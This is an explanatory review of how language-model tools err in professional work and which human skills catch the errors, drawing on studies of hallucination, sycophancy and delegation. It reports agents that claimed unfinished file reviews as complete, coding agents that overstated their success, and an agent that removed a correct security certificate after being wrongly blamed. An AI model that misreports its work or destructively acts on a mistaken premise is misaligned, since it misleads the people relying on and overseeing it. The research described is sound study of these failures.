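# Skill gaps and AI error in professional work: what people need to know to use and check language-model tools

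## How language-model tools fail and what skills catch the failures

A language-model tool is software that produces text, code or analysis with a large language model, a statistical model of language fitted to a very large body of text. ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. Some of these tools work as agents and carry out several steps on their own, such as searching a database, editing files or running code. Doctors, lawyers, programmers and consultants now give these tools work they once did themselves, and are still responsible for the result. The tools make mistakes, and how much harm a mistake does depends largely on whether the user notices it. That depends on what the user knows and on how much time, attention and reason they have to check.

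### How a model produces an answer

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, they fit it to a huge collection of text until it can assign a sensible probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write an answer, the program picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats. In post-training, the developers use examples and ratings to adjust the model so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Many tools now also search the web or write out intermediate reasoning at length before answering. All of this helps, but the basic process doesn't check the finished sentence against the facts.

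Language models produce false statements even if their training text contains none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by comparing writing correct sentences with an easier task, sorting sentences into valid and invalid ones. Any model that writes can also be used to sort, by counting a sentence as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They prove that a model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting, minus two correction terms that are often small. So wherever valid and invalid sentences are hard to tell apart, the model will write invalid ones. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but a thousand people's birthdays reveal nothing about the next person's. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the theory predicts that a freshly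 pretrained model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Such output, false or invented but presented as fact, is usually called hallucination. The same argument explains why fluency is no sign of correctness. Grammar, professional tone and the layout of a legal citation recur millions of times in the training text, so the model learns them almost perfectly, but a particular case number or dose may have appeared once or never. Readers learn to treat fluency as evidence of knowledge because people who command a field's language usually know something about the field, but that inference is unreliable for a model's output.

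Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists after post-training because of how models are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. If tests took off a point for each wrong answer, a guess would score 2*p* − 1 on average, which is above zero only if *p* is above one half. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, which has an interest in how others score its models, but the arithmetic holds regardless. Kalai and colleagues also reject the popular view that hallucination comes from producing one word at a time, since people speak one word at a time too.

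### The failures a professional meets

**Invented facts and sources.** A lawyer who asks for precedents may get the name, court and year of a judgment that does not exist. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a range of models make such errors on difficult questions about law, medicine, research and programming. The models were told to cite sources for their factual claims, and a separate model fetched the cited documents and compared them with the claims. On the research questions, the reference itself was wrong or untraceable for 28% of the claims GPT-5.2 made from memory, and for 6% when it could search the web. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 39% and 7%.

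Programmers encounter the same fault when a model recommends installing a code package that doesn't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned were invented, depending on the model. The rate for the best model of 2024 was 3.6%. The five included small models such as GPT-5.4-mini, so the strongest tools may do better.

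**Real sources misdescribed.** A consultant's draft cites a real industry survey for a growth figure that the survey doesn't contain. Web search helps much less with this kind of error. Fan and colleagues found that even with web access, the cited document did not support 52% of GPT-5.2's research claims and 30% of Opus 4.5's. One model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of test questions, but said the set covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that do not change over time. Looking up the title would confirm that the paper exists but would not reveal the error.

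Averaged over all four fields, the hallucination rate for these two models was 30% and 38% with search, and 54% to 60% without. These rates are high, but the researchers chose questions that call for obscure knowledge, and both models have since had stronger successors. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), which had models analyse databases, found no hallucinations for most models and under 5% for the rest, though it counted as hallucinations only true facts that the model could not have drawn from the data. Rates also depend on the length of the text. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) asked models about things that the supplied documents never mentioned. With 32,000 tokens of text, the best of 35 models made up an answer 1.2% of the time, and with 200,000 tokens (about one long book) no model stayed below 10%. Because error rates vary this much, a professional who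 applies one figure to every job will be wrong about most of them.

**Agreement with the user's mistake.** A manager asks why sales fell in March, when they in fact rose, and gets four plausible reasons for the fall. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. A likely source is post-training, because the human raters whose judgments shape the models prefer answers that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) recounts. *RPCBench* (2026) tested eleven models on requests for recommendations that rested on a flawed premise. The models pointed out the flaw about half the time. They objected to only 0.55% of sound requests, so an objection is worth taking seriously, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the premise is sound.

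An agent that agrees with a user's mistaken claim may also act on it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this by letting agents reach a correct result, then sending them a message that wrongly blamed that result for a later fault. In one case, an infrastructure manager blamed a website's security certificate. The agent found that no replacement was available, recognised that removing the certificate would shut down secure access to the site, and removed it anyway. The agent could not get the evidence that would have settled the matter, so it should have left the work alone and asked for that evidence. The worst of the 14 recent models tested damaged correct work in 60% of runs. Stronger models often did so after retrieving evidence that supported the original work.

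Language-model tools can make mistakes because of **missing context**. For example, a tool might draft a letter to a client without the notes from last week's call, in which the client changed her mind. Sometimes the tool itself causes the gap. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) describes agents whose calendar search returns at most five results, a limit stated in their instructions. When five events come back, the agent treats them as the complete list, and its answer gives no sign that any might be missing.

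**Uneven ability across tasks that look equally hard.** A tool can apply a complicated rule correctly and then get an exception to an exception wrong in the next paragraph. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that on rules with three levels of exceptions, Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 90% and GPT-5-mini to 75%. Opus 4.6 then rose from 89.7% in March to 98.5% in April under the same model name, so a user's experience of a tool can go out of date without notice.

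Solving a problem and recognizing that it has no valid solution are also different abilities. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) paired sound engineering problems with flawed versions. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 solved similar numbers of the sound problems (16 and 19 of 25), but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 flawed versions and Opus 4.8 rejected only 7. A second round of testing did not reproduce the gap between Opus 4.8 and its successor, so the exact counts are uncertain. Errors in the tests can also make models look worse than they are. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-marked several physics benchmarks and traced 63% of the apparent model errors they audited to faults in the benchmarks.

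**Unfinished or invalid work reported as done.** An agent asked to review forty contracts may open thirty and deliver a memo on all forty. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five file-review jobs and compared the final reports with logs of what the agents had opened. The agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs, even though a file counted as touched if a single distinctive line of it appeared in the log. Four in five of the reports on those incomplete runs were misleading: 52.8% claimed a full review and another 27.5% omitted the gap. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents missed 58% of them in runs where they falsely claimed full coverage, compared with 32% in runs where they touched every file. The jobs were designed to make thoroughness difficult, and simpler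 ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates don't apply to every task.

The figure is lower in ordinary use, but still high. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the session records and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Among the false claims that users had challenged and agents then admitted, overstated success was by far the most common. In one case, an agent said its change would ensure that certain database tables existed. It had made the change, but the new code discarded every instruction it was meant to run. The user found out by restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

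Such mistakes accumulate when nobody checks the work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, chains of twenty requests, each building on the code left by the last. The agents completed 95% of individual requests but only 51% of the chains, and they completed only 39% of the chains without missing a request or breaking a test along the way. That 39% is close to the 36% expected from compounding a 95% success rate over twenty requests. The agents were also unreliable at checking code, correctly judging whether a finished piece was correct 53% of the time. When they were told by an outside check only that it had failed, and were given one chance to repair the code, they completed 59% of the chains.

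### What has improved since 2023

Language models have improved a good deal at office tasks since 2023. Styles and Miller ran 24 models on the same 690 simulated tasks, such as booking meetings and updating customer records. GPT-3.5-turbo, from early 2023, completed 31% of them and did unintended harm, such as sending an email to the wrong person, in 39%. Claude Fable 5, from 2026, completed 98% and did harm in 1.9%. The tasks and answers have been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on them, and a real inbox is messier than the simulated one. Even after generous allowance for both, the change is large.

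Progress on other failures is less even. Models invent far fewer references when they can search the web, and in tests by Fan and colleagues, newer models hallucinated less than their predecessors. But the rate of invented package names has barely changed. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested offered users more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant trend since 2024. Smyth and colleagues found that when a review was incomplete, more capable models were about as likely as weaker ones to misreport it. The failures that are easiest to spot have declined fastest, so a larger share of the remaining failures is hard to spot.

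### Three kinds of competence

Three kinds of knowledge help a pharmacist check a tool's answer about whether two drugs are safe together. The first is *domain expertise*, her knowledge of the subject. She knows the interaction, or at least recognises an implausible answer. The second is *AI literacy*, knowledge of how the tools work and where they fail. She knows that a tool may cite a real guideline for a claim the guideline doesn't make, so she opens the guideline. The third is accurate judgment of her own knowledge, which leads her to ask a colleague if the patient is a newborn and she rarely deals with newborns.

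People can have any one of these competences without the others. A senior oncologist may not know that a tool can invent a citation, and an engineer who builds language models may be unable to judge a tax opinion. The table shows a rough match between failures and competences, inferred from how each failure arises rather than measured.

| Failure | What exposes it | Competence it mainly calls for |
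|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Looking the source up | AI literacy, to know that the look-up is needed |
| Real source misdescribed | Reading the passage cited | Domain expertise |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | Doubting one's own premise | Judgment of one's own knowledge |
| Missing context | Knowing what the tool never received | Domain expertise and AI literacy |
| Uneven ability | Trying the tool on cases with known answers | AI literacy |
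| Unfinished work reported as done | Comparing the report with files, logs or test results | AI literacy, then domain expertise to judge the work |

Several terms describe what happens when these competences fall short. *Overreliance* means accepting wrong output or using the tool where it should not be used, and *underreliance* means rejecting correct output. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that both are behaviours, while trust is a state of mind, so someone in a hurry can rely on a tool they distrust. *Automation bias* is the habit of giving a machine's advice more weight than the evidence warrants, which researchers have measured in trials with professionals. *Calibration* is the match between how reliable a person thinks something is and how reliable it is. People can be badly calibrated about themselves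 as well as about a tool, as when a user expects nine in ten of a tool's citations to be correct and only six in ten are.

### From the tool's error to the released work

In the usual account, a tool's mistake becomes a professional's mistake in three steps: the tool errs, the user does not notice, and the work goes out. The number of errors that go out depends on both of the first two steps. Suppose a memo makes 100 claims, 30 of them wrong, and the checker's *catch rate* (the share of errors found) is 80%. The *residual error* is the six errors that remain. Now suppose a better tool gets only 5 claims wrong, but the checker has become less careful and catches only 20% of them. Four errors remain, only two fewer than before, even though the tool made one-sixth as many.

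If people fail at the second step because they lack skill, then teaching them about the subject or the tool should raise the catch rate, even if nothing else changes. Rival explanations lead to different predictions.

Time pressure is the simplest explanation for why people miss errors. To test their automatic checker, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students verify the claims in ten model answers, a little over 120 in total. It took them around ten hours, or about five minutes per claim and an hour per answer. The students agreed with each other more than 92% of the time, so people with suitable training can do the job, but not in the few minutes most users would give it. If this explanation is right, experts also miss errors when hurried, and extra time would help more than extra training.

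Incentives matter even when someone has time to check. Ibrahim and colleagues say reliance depends on how correct a person believes the tool to be, how correct they believe themselves to be, and what is at stake for them. AI literacy affects the first belief and self-knowledge affects the second, but the stakes are not a matter of skill. If a firm rewards output and the client suffers the consequences of mistakes, a competent employee may suspect an error and send the work anyway. The three-step account doesn't cover that case, because the user did notice the problem.

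The last rival explanation for missed errors is that human attention is limited, which training may not change much. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate chatbot answers over three rounds. As the tasks grew denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and missed well-formed wrong answers. The result is more telling because evaluating was their only task, but the study changed both the tasks and the scoring forms between rounds, so it can't isolate the cause.

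Real incidents seldom show which of these explanations is right. In the 2023 case that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, lawyers filed a brief with six court decisions that did not exist. A lack of domain expertise can hardly explain this, since looking up a case is a basic legal skill. The lawyers may not have known that a tool could invent a case, which would be a gap in AI literacy, or they may have skipped a step they knew they should take.

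### Bainbridge and the task that is left over

The worry about attention is much older than language models. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", an essay about the people who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator with an odd collection of remaining tasks, plus the duty to watch the machine and step in when it fails. That duty is harder than the old job in several ways. People cannot keep their attention for long on something that almost never goes wrong. They step in only when conditions are abnormal, which takes more skill than routine running, and they have lost some of that skill through lack of practice. They must also judge whether the machine is performing well, even though the designers installed it because it performs better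 than a human operator.

Much of this applies to office work. A lawyer who writes a memo herself learns the sources as she writes, while one who reviews a tool's memo has to decide whether to learn them. At the rate Styles and Miller measured for the best agent, a reviewer would see one harmful action in about every fifty tasks, which is rare enough for attention to drift. The comparison is weaker on timing, because Bainbridge's operators often had to act within minutes, whereas a lawyer or analyst can usually hold a draft until somebody has read the sources. The limit for them is more often how much work that reading takes.

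## Choosing which work to give the tool

How carefully a draft needs checking depends on how often the tool gets that kind of job wrong, so giving it a job involves predicting how well it will do. An auditor who gives a tool forty leases to summarise is predicting that the summaries will need only a light check. If she is wrong, she will spend the afternoon repairing them, or miss the errors and sign them. Most people make this prediction quickly, from how hard the job looks and how the tool did last time, which are both poor guides.

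### The consulting experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-known evidence, from an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The results first appeared as a working paper in September 2023, and *Organization Science* published the final version in March 2026 (Harvard Business School, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, 2026). The experiment tested the 2023 version of GPT-4, which is several generations behind today's models.

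The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to three groups. One worked without AI, one had GPT-4, and one had GPT-4 plus brief training in writing prompts. About half the consultants did a job that the researchers expected GPT-4 to do well. They invented a shoe for a neglected market and developed the idea through 18 smaller tasks, such as dividing up the customers and writing a press release. The other half advised a chief executive on which of a clothing company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet of sales figures and notes from interviews with managers. The researchers designed this case so that the spreadsheet alone pointed to the wrong brand. GPT-4 usually missed the reason, which a careful reader could find in the interviews.

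On the shoe job, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. Graders also scored their work higher, by 32% in the published version and by more than 40% in the working paper. On the clothing case, the working paper reports that 84.5% of the consultants without AI chose the right brand, against 70% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who also received instruction in prompting. Graders rated the recommendations written with AI as better argued, even when the answer was wrong.

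The 60% result is the most awkward one for anyone planning a training course. If the arms were of equal size, each had about 125 people on this task, and the ten-point difference between the two GPT-4 arms could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude only that the instruction did not help. It taught people how to get more out of the tool, but the consultants needed to know not to use it for this task, or at least to work through the task separately.

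The researchers chose the clothing case because GPT-4 would fail at it, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure how often consultants go wrong with AI in general. A current model might well solve the case. The idea in the paper's title has lasted better. The "frontier" is the boundary between the jobs a tool does well and the jobs it does badly. It is jagged because it doesn't follow how hard people find the work, and both jobs in the study looked like ordinary work to a consultant.

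### Why people predict badly

Success at one task is much weaker evidence about neighbouring tasks for a language model than for a person. Abilities tend to go together in people, so if a colleague drafts a difficult merger agreement well, it is reasonable to trust her with a simple lease. People make the same inference about language models.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this habit in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They collected about 19,000 examples of people seeing how a question was answered and then judging whether the same respondent would get a different question right. The questions came from 79 tasks in standard tests of language models. People's judgments were consistent enough that a program could predict them, but the models' successes and failures did not follow the same pattern. People see a stronger model succeed more often, so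 they give it more jobs, including some it fails. When mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can therefore do worse than a weaker one on the jobs people choose to give it.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people become warier of a tool after watching it fail at an easy job than after watching it fail at a hard one. One might expect this, because an easy failure shows that how hard a job is for people is no guide to whether the tool will get it right. In the study, 577 American adults each watched a tool attempt ten diagrams, of which it got one, three or five wrong. The errors fell on the simplest diagrams for some people and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

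The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But bids fell as errors increased, from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. On these terms, a tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth 45 cents a try, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25. The tool's value therefore fell by 20 cents, while bids fell by only 6. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted themselves as much as the tool.

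Earlier experiments cited by Anthis and colleagues found that people think less of a system after it fails at something easy. Their own study found a small effect of that kind in a questionnaire about what people expected from AI. So people may notice that an error was odd and still rely on the tool about as much as before. Anthis and colleagues suggest that what matters is whether users can learn the pattern of errors. For example, people don't mind that a calculator can't write a letter because they already know its limits.

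### Developers who thought they were faster

People can also misjudge how well the tool did on a job they have just finished. Between February and June 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI.

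Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. At that rate, a job that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, and the developer would believe it took 48. Economists and machine-learning researchers whom METR asked for forecasts expected savings of nearly 40%.

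These developers had worked on their projects for years and knew unwritten conventions that the tool did not. They spent time reading the code it suggested, then rejected more than half of it. It is less clear why they didn't notice the lost time, but waiting for a tool and tidying up after it may feel less like work than writing code.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial, to which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones brought more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, and METR also considers the data unreliable.

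Developers had come to like the tools so much that it was hard to measure how much time they saved. Some refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided any job that would take him twenty hours by hand but two with AI, the kind that would have shown a large saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Some developers ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, which made the time spent on a task hard to define. METR thinks that the true saving is probably larger than its estimates and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it can't say by how much.

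The original slowdown is therefore out of date as a measure of the tools, but it isn't obvious that better tools remove the gap between belief and measurement. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week and truthfully say the tool saved days, though she would never have spent a week on a dashboard. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

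Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied to the survey, and METR had no measured times to compare with their answers. It looked closely at the seven people who reported a gain in value of ten times or more. Two of them had published work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both claims were too high.

### Knowing how good you are yourself

To decide whether to give the tool a task, users need an accurate idea of their own ability as well as the tool's. A tool that is right 75% of the time is a good choice for someone who would be right 60% of the time alone, but a bad one for someone who would be right 90% of the time.

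Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, measured how much this matters. They showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. For half of the photographs, some participants also saw an estimate from an image classifier. The classifier was not a language model, but the task is useful here because every photograph has a right answer, and 160 answers are enough to measure a person's ability separately from their self-knowledge.

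The researchers defined ability as the share of photographs a person correctly sorted as above or below 21. They measured self-knowledge by comparing that share with the person's average confidence. Someone who is 90% sure on average and right 65% of the time is overconfident by 25 points. Four in five participants were overconfident, and the average overconfidence across the whole group was 10.6 points.

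With the computer's help, accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points from 65.5%. People of lower ability gained more. Among people of equal ability, Caplin and colleagues found that the better calibrated gained about 1.4 points more for each standard deviation of calibration. The largest gains, nearly 10 points, went to people who were bad at the task and knew it. Overconfident people lost most on photographs where the computer was right, because they overruled it, while underconfident people lost most where it was wrong, because they followed it.

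The program was better at the task than 94% of people working alone, and 68% of the people who had its help would have scored higher by copying its answers. These conditions favour anyone willing to defer to the program. The researchers also told participants that it was better than the average person and worse than the best, whereas a lawyer using a tool to review a contract gets no such comparison. The researchers measured calibration without changing it, so well-calibrated participants may differ from the others in some other way that explains their gains, although the result held after controlling for scores on a reasoning test.

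### Does AI narrow or widen differences in skill?

In the photograph experiment, help from AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker performers by about a third. Many studies of language models have had similar results, and *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant helped customer-support agents resolve 15% more issues an hour, with gains of 30% or more for novices and little for the most experienced. At Boston Consulting Group, the half of consultants who started out weaker improved by about 43% on the shoe job, and the stronger half by 17%.

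Cruces and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants read an email from an imaginary boss, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With an assistant built on GPT-4.1, the gap shrank by three-quarters, to 0.14. When participants who had used the assistant then answered questions about the same problem without it, the less educated group scored 0.20 lower. The assistant had improved that group's replies more than their understanding, though there was no sign that using it had harmed anyone's understanding.

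Other studies found the opposite. Daniotti and colleagues found that the gains among more than 160,000 software developers were concentrated among experienced ones. Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. The adviser made no difference on average, because businesses that had been doing well improved and those that had been doing badly got worse. Roldan found that an AI assistant helped the stronger speakers most in a university debating competition.

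A small calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose an expert gets a certain kind of job right 80% of the time and a beginner 60%. Both now start from a tool's answer. The expert notices every wrong answer and redoes the job, with her usual 80% chance of success, while the beginner notices none. (Real people are less extreme, and this assumes that the jobs the tool gets wrong are no harder for people than the rest.)

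| | Beginner right | Expert right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Tool right 90% of the time | 90% | 98% | 8 points |
| Tool right 50% of the time | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Tool right 50% of the time, and a test exposes every error | 80% | 90% | 10 points |

A reliable tool narrows the gap between the beginner and the expert because it supplies most of the skill the beginner lacks. The gap widens when the tool is unreliable, since the beginner ends up worse off than before and the expert better off. In the last row, the tool is no more reliable, but a test shows anyone when an answer is wrong. The beginner then redoes the failed answers himself, and the gap narrows.

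On this view, fast feedback and clear right answers matter because they help a beginner spot mistakes that would otherwise take expertise to notice. A support agent often learns within minutes whether the customer's problem has gone away. An entrepreneur who follows bad advice on pricing may not find out for months, and even then can't be sure that the advice was to blame. But the studies did not set out to vary how quickly people learned of errors, so this explanation is after the fact, and some of the evidence doesn't fit it well. The Argentine task had no single right answer and gave no feedback, yet the gap narrowed. This was presumably because GPT-4.1 was good at the task and all the information it needed was on the screen, and a beginner needs little help noticing errors when the tool rarely makes them.

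Software fits this pattern least well. Beginners can check a program by running it, so they ought to benefit from the tool. In three field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers, an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26% on average, and by more for less experienced developers. Daniotti and colleagues found that experienced developers gained more, using a much larger body of data but without random assignment. One possible reason is that running a program tests only part of what makes it good. An experienced developer can also see whether new code duplicates something elsewhere in the project or will be hard to change next year.

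Researchers also disagree about which skill matters. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) describe an experiment in which 179 students studied how language models work, some using the free version of ChatGPT and others using ordinary resources such as textbooks and videos. After three days, the ChatGPT group scored 56% on a test and the others scored 48%. Students' grades and earlier knowledge did not predict who gained most from the tool, but their skill in using it did. Anand and Idan define this skill as the ability to write clear prompts, check the answers and refine the request.

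That result would make AI literacy more important than domain expertise, but there are reasons to doubt it. The paper says in one place that students rated their own AI literacy, and in another that it was inferred from their behaviour. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, against 9 from the group with it, which makes the groups harder to compare. And with so few people, failing to detect an effect of earlier knowledge is weak evidence that there was none. Anand and Idan suspect that students who knew very little struggled because they didn't know what to ask. Beginners who received a list of the topics to cover, in a sensible order, scored 45%, compared with 38% for beginners with ChatGPT alone. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. The advantage of the list fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but it makes sense, because the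 list gave beginners a piece of domain expertise by showing them what a complete answer should contain.

### Questions to ask before handing over a job

These studies suggest some questions for the user, though none of them tested whether asking the questions leads to better choices.

A job is a better candidate for the tool if the tool has already done that same job with the same kind of material and someone has checked the results. Success at a similar job is weak evidence. The auditor could give the tool some leases that she has already summarised herself and compare the two versions. Even ten correct summaries in a row could mislead her, because a tool that gets a quarter of leases wrong will still manage that about one time in eighteen. To be reasonably sure that it fails on fewer than one lease in ten, she would need about thirty straight successes, and she would have to repeat the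 test when the supplier changes the model.

She should also ask what she knows about the job that the tool doesn't. The developers in METR's first trial had years of unwritten knowledge about their projects. In the consulting case, the tool could have had everything it needed, but the decisive facts were in the interviews, and the numbers looked complete without them. Jobs that depend on an exception, a client's history or a remark in a meeting are poor candidates for the tool unless someone can write down the information it lacks.

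The choice also depends on how a mistake would come to light. An error in a formula that has to reproduce last year's accounts will show up within a minute, but an error in a forecast of next year's demand won't, and one in a legal opinion can stay hidden until somebody relies on it. When nothing else will expose an error, the safety of the job depends on the user's ability to recognise a wrong answer. Users need to judge that ability honestly, and they more often overestimate it than underestimate it. Someone who has never done this kind of work, and knows nobody who could check the result, is in the position of the beginner in the third row of the table.

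The expected time to delegate a job is the time to explain it, plus the time to check the result, plus the time to do the job by hand multiplied by the chance of having to. Delegating saves time if this total is less than the time to do the job by hand. If a job takes an hour by hand, five minutes to explain and fifteen to check, and the tool fails half the time, delegating takes 50 minutes on average and saves ten. If checking takes half an hour, delegating takes 65 minutes on average, five more than doing the job by hand. People judge these times badly from memory, so it is worth timing a few jobs both ways. It is also worth asking whether the job would be done at all without the tool.

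People can often give the tool only part of a job. The consultants with the clothing case could have read the interviews, worked through the spreadsheet and chosen the brand themselves, then let GPT-4 write the memo, since it wrote better memos than they did.

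## Instructing the tool and steering it

Even when a job suits the tool, the user has to describe the job and use the answer. The clearest evidence of how much can go wrong at these steps comes from medicine, where researchers have compared what a model gets right alone with what people get right when they use it.

### Patients with a capable model

In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied 1,298 members of the British public. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), these ranged from a young man with a severe headache after a night out to a new mother who was always breathless and exhausted. Participants had to say what the condition might be and what to do about it, from self-care to calling an ambulance.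 Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine.

When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. VentureBeat reported from an early version of the paper that participants using the same models named one in at most 34.5% of cases, compared with 47.0% for the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, compared with 44.2% for the people using them, who did no better than the control group.

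Accuracy fell about as much during conversations with GPT-4o as after them. On its own, the model scored 94.7%, according to The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. In conversations with participants, it named a relevant condition 65.7% of the time, a drop of about 29 points caused by what people told it and how it responded. Accuracy fell at least 31 more points between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

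One participant whose scenario described gallstones told Command R+ about severe stomach pains after a takeaway, but not where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant concluded the same. Small differences in wording also mattered. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two people given the scenario of a bleed around the brain. Both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the "worst headache ever" had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told them to get help immediately. The other wrote "terrible headache" and was advised to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would have asked the second person how quickly the headache began, but the participant had no reason to think it mattered.

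Participants then had to choose among the models' suggestions, which averaged 2.2 possible conditions per conversation. They put forward about 1.3, of which roughly a third were right. Choosing well between two plausible diagnoses takes some of the medical knowledge that people had turned to the model for. Participants may also have distrusted the right answer or not taken it in. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of such studies, class the Oxford trial among those that measured what people relied on but not whether they doubted or checked the advice.

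The Oxford team also had another language model play the patient in the same scenarios, using everyday language. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, so having to converse explains only part of the loss. Much of the rest comes from how real people converse.

The participants were acting out a script, though, and somebody with real gallstones can feel where the pain is. The researchers did the study in late 2024 with the models of that time, without the background instructions that a product like ChatGPT adds. A newer model might make up for a patient's vague description by asking better questions.

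*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test of this, run in July 2026 with three more recent models and four scripted patients. One patient opens with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and only later mentions diabetes and a skipped insulin injection, which make this a possible emergency. In 9 of the 12 combinations of patient and model, the first reply gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. The models did better with a patient who began with "chest hurt", presumably because that sounds alarming.

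Hua and colleagues then gave the models short instructions to ask first about whatever was most likely to change the urgency of the case, correct any unsafe plan, recommend the right level of care, and write a summary that the patient could read to a clinician. The number of cases in which a model gave advice before the patient had answered any questions fell from 9 of 12 to none. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication in its first reply, up from none without the instructions. The researchers ran each combination once and wrote the patients, instructions and scoring rules themselves, so the counts are only a demonstration. The results suggest that such instructions can make a model ask before it advises, without guaranteeing that it asks the right question.

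### Physicians without training

If lay people struggled in the Oxford study because they didn't know which facts matter, physicians should do much better. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 American physicians in late 2023. All of them could use their normal reference works, and half also had GPT-4. They had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

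Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, well above the physicians who had access to it, when a researcher gave it the whole case and a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand.

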